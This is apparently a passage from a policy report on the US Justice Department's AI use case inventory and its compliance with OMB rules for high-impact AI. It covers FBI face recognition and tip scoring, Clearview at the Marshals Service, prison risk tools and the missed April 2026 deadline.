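If the department publishes its plan, the title might not contain the words "artificial intelligence". An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order applies to agencies' websites, reports, policy documents and letters, but not to statutes (Giella, *Trump’s superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

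To define super intelligence, the order uses a statutory definition of ordinary AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. The definition does not require AI to surpass human abilities, as the technology industry's usual meaning does, so it can include software that sorts tips for the FBI.

The change of name does not affect which systems need safeguards. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different statute, and the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. OMB or Congress would have to adopt such a definition before it could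 change the memorandum's scope.

For now, agencies use both "super intelligence (SI)" and "artificial intelligence (AI)". The Department of Justice says on its web page that it uses the first term, but it also describes its inventory of "artificial intelligence (AI) use cases", the term in the act that requires the inventory. The Federal Trade Commission has an "SI compliance plan", so a search for the Justice Department's plan should cover both names. The department's new Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is separate from the governance of the department's own systems.

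## High-impact AI at the FBI, the DEA and other components

Without a current compliance plan from the Department of Justice (DOJ), outsiders have to judge the department's AI mainly from its use case inventory. The inventory grew from four entries to 315 in about two years. Much of this growth probably came from fuller reporting, because the department had previously left out some well-known tools.

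| Inventory | Entries | Rights- or safety-impacting, or high-impact | FBI entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 4 | Not reported | 1 |
| Enlarged 2023 version | 15 | Not reported | 5 |
| 2024 | 241 | 124 | 19 |
| 2025 | 315 | 114 | 50 |

Counts of the department's AI uses in 2023 conflict because it later expanded that year's inventory. The early version lists four uses, one each at the DEA, the FBI, the Justice Management Division and the Tax Division. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* still gives that total. The later version lists fifteen. At least one addition, an FBI project using Amazon's image-analysis software, was missing from a governmentwide list posted in September 2023, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Fifteen is the better figure, and the department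 evidently used it to calculate the 1,507% rise to 241 entries in 2024 reported in DOJ's *AI Inventory*. The totals for 2024 and 2025 also vary by one between sources.

None of the fifteen entries mentioned face recognition. In *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal panel of outside experts, objected to this omission. The FBI had used face recognition in criminal investigations for almost a decade, and Congress's auditors had reported significant use at the DEA, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The auditors explained that the department had left these programs out as "sensitive", a decision it could make without outside oversight. NAIAC wanted agencies to disclose that a tool exists even when they have to keep its operational details secret.

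The department moved closer to this approach in 2024. All 42 components answered its request for information. The department said it had applied the Freedom of Information Act's standard and preferred to withhold parts of an entry rather than all of it. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies may not withhold a use to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. They must report uses withheld from the public to OMB, but do not have to report AI in national security systems or the intelligence community.

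The number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI the department uses. The department gives a commercial tool one entry if several components use it only for the same purpose, and it has merged the entries for its many litigation tools, although their AI features differ. Similar systems at different components can also get separate entries. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *AI in the Federal Government* found only about 100 to 110 distinct uses among 240 entries for 2024, and twelve of the entries were for license plate reader systems.

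In 2025, 188 of the 315 entries were active, and about 62% of the deployed uses were for law enforcement, according to MeriTalk. Yet the share of entries in the categories that need safeguards fell from about half in 2024 to just over a third. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* lists 124 rights- or safety-impacting uses at the department, compared with 114 high-impact uses in 2025. The share fell partly because many of the department's newer projects are administrative.

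Reclassification explains another part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the downgrade by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis", which is broader because a decision can have more than one.

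### The FBI's nine high-impact uses

The FBI's nine high-impact uses include verifying identities, matching biometric data, translating languages and tracking vehicles across locations and over time. All nine were already in operation when the department published its inventory in early 2026. None had a completed impact assessment, and work on fail-safes and monitoring was still in progress. The FBI was not yet violating M-25-21, because the memorandum's deadline was about two months away, but the department's earlier deadline for assessing and testing every such use, the end of 2025, had passed.

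The entries contain little information about how well the systems work. Vendors built eight of the nine systems, but the FBI did not name the vendors, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. Three entries clearly labeled as face recognition have deployment dates in 2025, although the FBI has used the technology for years. The dates may refer to new versions, but the entries don't identify the older tools those versions replaced.

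One of the nine downgraded law enforcement uses appears to be the FBI's system for scoring tips from the public. According to the department's 2023 description, the system estimates the probability that a tip will be useful and puts the most urgent tips first. It also scores social media posts directed to the FBI, and staff receive only those above a threshold. The score is in effect the whole basis for not reading a post below the threshold. If the FBI still uses the system this way, it is hard to defend the position that the score is less than a principal basis for that decision, because a missed post could contain a threat to someone's life.

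The FBI has its own CAIO and its own review body, the AI Ethics Council, founded in 2021. The fullest public account of the council is the 2024 *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* by the department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG). An FBI team that wants to use AI submits a form describing the purpose, benefits, risks, privacy issues and monitoring plans, then meets the council, which decides by majority vote. If the proposal fails, the team must revise or abandon it. The auditors do not mention any accuracy test in this procedure.

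The council approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, taking an average of 40 days each. It had approved 19 of them by the end of 2023, when the public inventory listed at most five FBI uses. Some of the unlisted uses may not have been in operation yet, but the difference suggests that the early inventories left out a lot.

In 2024 the FBI paused all but urgent reviews because M-24-10 and other new rules had changed what the council needed to check. By July, 17 proposals had been waiting for an average of 173 days. In October 2024 the FBI published a directive that requires a governance board above the council, and it planned to resume reviews in January 2025.

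FBI staff told the auditors that vendors may build AI into ordinary products without disclosing it, and that the bureau usually lacks the list of software components it would need to find out. Employees could therefore use AI that the council hasn't reviewed and the inventory doesn't list.

FBI officials also told the auditors that the entire bureau belongs to the intelligence community, which is exempt from the minimum practices. On that reading, even face recognition in an ordinary robbery case would be exempt. The statute is narrower, however, and the department classified nine FBI uses as high-impact, which suggests that it does not apply the exemption so broadly. The officials said the FBI's own AI policies apply to every use.

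### The DEA

The DEA's only entry in the 2023 inventory was a laboratory program that estimates which region a heroin or cocaine sample came from. The program is unusually easy to test because the laboratory can inspect its code and check its estimates against samples of known origin. An error is also unlikely to lead agents to investigate the wrong person.

The DEA's license plate readers raise more serious questions because they can reveal where drivers have been. NAIAC noted that the 2023 inventory omitted plate readers, but the 2024 inventory included a DEA system. The agency's privacy official also issued the *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National License Plate Reader Program* (2024), which the department approved that December. The DEA could evidently acknowledge the program in public, but a privacy assessment does not replace testing.

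The Inspector General's audit covers little of the department's high-impact AI. Congress had ordered the audit to find out how well the FBI and the DEA were adopting AI for intelligence work. At the DEA, it examined the Office of National Security Intelligence, which has less than 1% of the agency's staff. The office used one AI tool, built by another intelligence agency, to sort and summarize foreign reports about drugs. The auditors thought the office should look for more uses for AI, since it was producing about 800 intelligence products a month without automation.

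The FBI and the DEA agreed with all five of the audit's recommendations, according to DOJ OIG (2024). The recommendations concerned assessing AI needs, delegating purchasing powers and sending Congress overdue reports. The audit did not test plate readers or face recognition, so it offers no assurance about them.

The DEA's chief data officer is responsible for making sure that the agency's AI uses are listed in the inventory and follow department rules. In January 2024 the DEA drafted guidelines with a procedure for approving uses and a matrix for rating their risks. It delayed completing them to wait for a White House memorandum on AI in national security, which came out that October. The DEA was also piloting a generative AI tool.

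### Clearview AI at the Marshals Service

The Marshals Service, which tracks down fugitives, uses face recognition software from Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of images from the internet. The agency first reported this use in 2024. According to the 2025 inventory, the software "assists with the possible identification of an investigative subject". The department calls a match an "investigative lead" that is "never grounds for law enforcement actions", and it requires officers to corroborate the match by other means before acting.

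Suppose a deputy marshal has a photograph of an unknown man who helped a fugitive escape. Facial recognition software finds similar faces, and the deputy picks one and looks for other evidence. Under M-25-21, this use is high-impact only if the match is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect.

The department can reasonably argue that the match is not the main basis for an arrest. If phone records and fingerprints connect the man to the escape, the arrest rests mainly on them. But the other evidence has to be independent of the match. The software selects people who resemble the man in the photograph, so an eyewitness who sees a picture of the wrong man may also misidentify him.

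The argument is weaker for the decision to investigate him. The deputy may have had no other reason to look at this man, and searching his records or watching his home could significantly affect his privacy. M-25-21 covers "decisions or actions", not only arrests, so it would probably apply to the match. An agency could still argue that opening an inquiry has no significant effect until officers do something more intrusive.

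The FBI's practice is also evidence against treating "only a lead" as a complete answer. Its policy for its own face database treats a match as an investigative lead and not probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, yet its high-impact uses include face recognition. Critics point to wrongful arrests after mistaken matches elsewhere in policing, and Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told FedScoop that government surveillance has a long history of racism and xenophobia.

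If the Clearview use is high-impact, the Marshals Service could test it without the company's code but would have more trouble providing appeals. Someone deputies investigate and clear may never learn about the match, and M-25-21 does not require deputies to disclose it.

A department-wide policy could settle some of these questions. In December 2023, the FBI issued a directive on using face recognition and the Department of Justice issued an interim policy. The department intended the final version to incorporate M-24-10, which is no longer in force. Its AI page, *Super Intelligence*, does not list an interim or final face recognition policy. Without a published policy, outsiders can't tell whether the promise to corroborate Clearview matches applies to every component or only describes the Marshals Service's own practice.

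### Prison scores, travel patterns and other uses

The Bureau of Prisons uses a statistical tool called BRAVO to predict which new prisoners will break the rules and to assign security levels. It also predicts reoffending among current prisoners and sex offenders. Nobody can check a prediction about a particular prisoner when the bureau makes its decision, whereas officers can check a face match against other evidence about a past event. The bureau could measure error rates for different groups by comparing past predictions with what prisoners later did, though M-25-21 no longer explicitly requires that comparison.

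The Justice Department lists PATTERN, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending and their needs, as high-impact under another of its offices. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such a score could determine who gets access to programs and services. He also noted that AI can find substitutes for characteristics its designers tell it to ignore. The department classifies PATTERN as "agentic" AI, which usually means software that carries out tasks in several steps. The label may be a mistake, because the description of PATTERN sounds more like ordinary risk scoring.

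The ATF analyzes airline travel data to find "atypical" routes or passenger movements. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this could make people afraid to behave unusually. An unusual route is weak evidence of a crime, so the safeguards matter most if the ATF stops or questions travelers mainly because the software flagged them.

The Marshals Service is also considering Amazon's Rekognition software, which would compare new prisoners' faces with existing records to prevent duplicate records. A wrong match could attach another person's history to a prisoner's file. The department marked the planned use as high-impact but left blank its risk fields, which OMB requires only for fully deployed uses. In June 2020 Amazon stopped police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. That moratorium may not cover checks of prisoner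 records, but Amazon did not comment on whether it does.

The department's lawyers also have high-impact AI. The Civil Division had one AI use in 2024 and 17 in 2025, seven of them high-impact. Their purposes include reducing the backlog in immigration litigation and detecting fraud. The office that supports US attorneys uses a generative AI tool from Palantir, a data analytics company, to combine and analyze case information.

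### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. Justice did not respond and had not posted an updated inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department does not appear to have published an explanation since.

OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance, so Justice was at least late in reporting. It is less clear whether its systems also missed the deadline. The FBI may have finished its assessments without publishing the results, switched some systems off, or continued to use them in breach of the memorandum.

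No waiver or extension has come to light for the FBI, the DEA, the ATF, the Marshals Service, the Bureau of Prisons or any other component. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers, and totals for waivers covering secret uses, by the April deadline, but the department's AI page has no summaries and does not state that there are none. It is also not publicly known whether Justice received any of the extensions it had planned to rely on under M-24-10.

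A blank field in the inventory shows neither compliance nor a waiver. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, records blanks as "not stated" rather than "no". An entry of "in progress" shows only that the work was unfinished when the component reported it. Waivers were rare elsewhere as well. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived independent review for a document search tool, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

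Other agencies disclosed more. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. The Department of Homeland Security also missed the deadline, but it posted an updated inventory in July 2026 with most of the risk sections complete, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

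Homeland Security removed some safeguards instead of completing them. It decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the risk information it had already published. It also downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, explaining that the database served as an advanced search function and that its output was not a principal basis for any decision. The Justice Department could make much the same argument about Clearview.

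Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of Homeland Security, returned a plate reader tool to pilot status and removed its risk information, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Justice could try the same with the FBI's vehicle tracking, because limited pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices. It would need a chief AI officer to certify the pilot.
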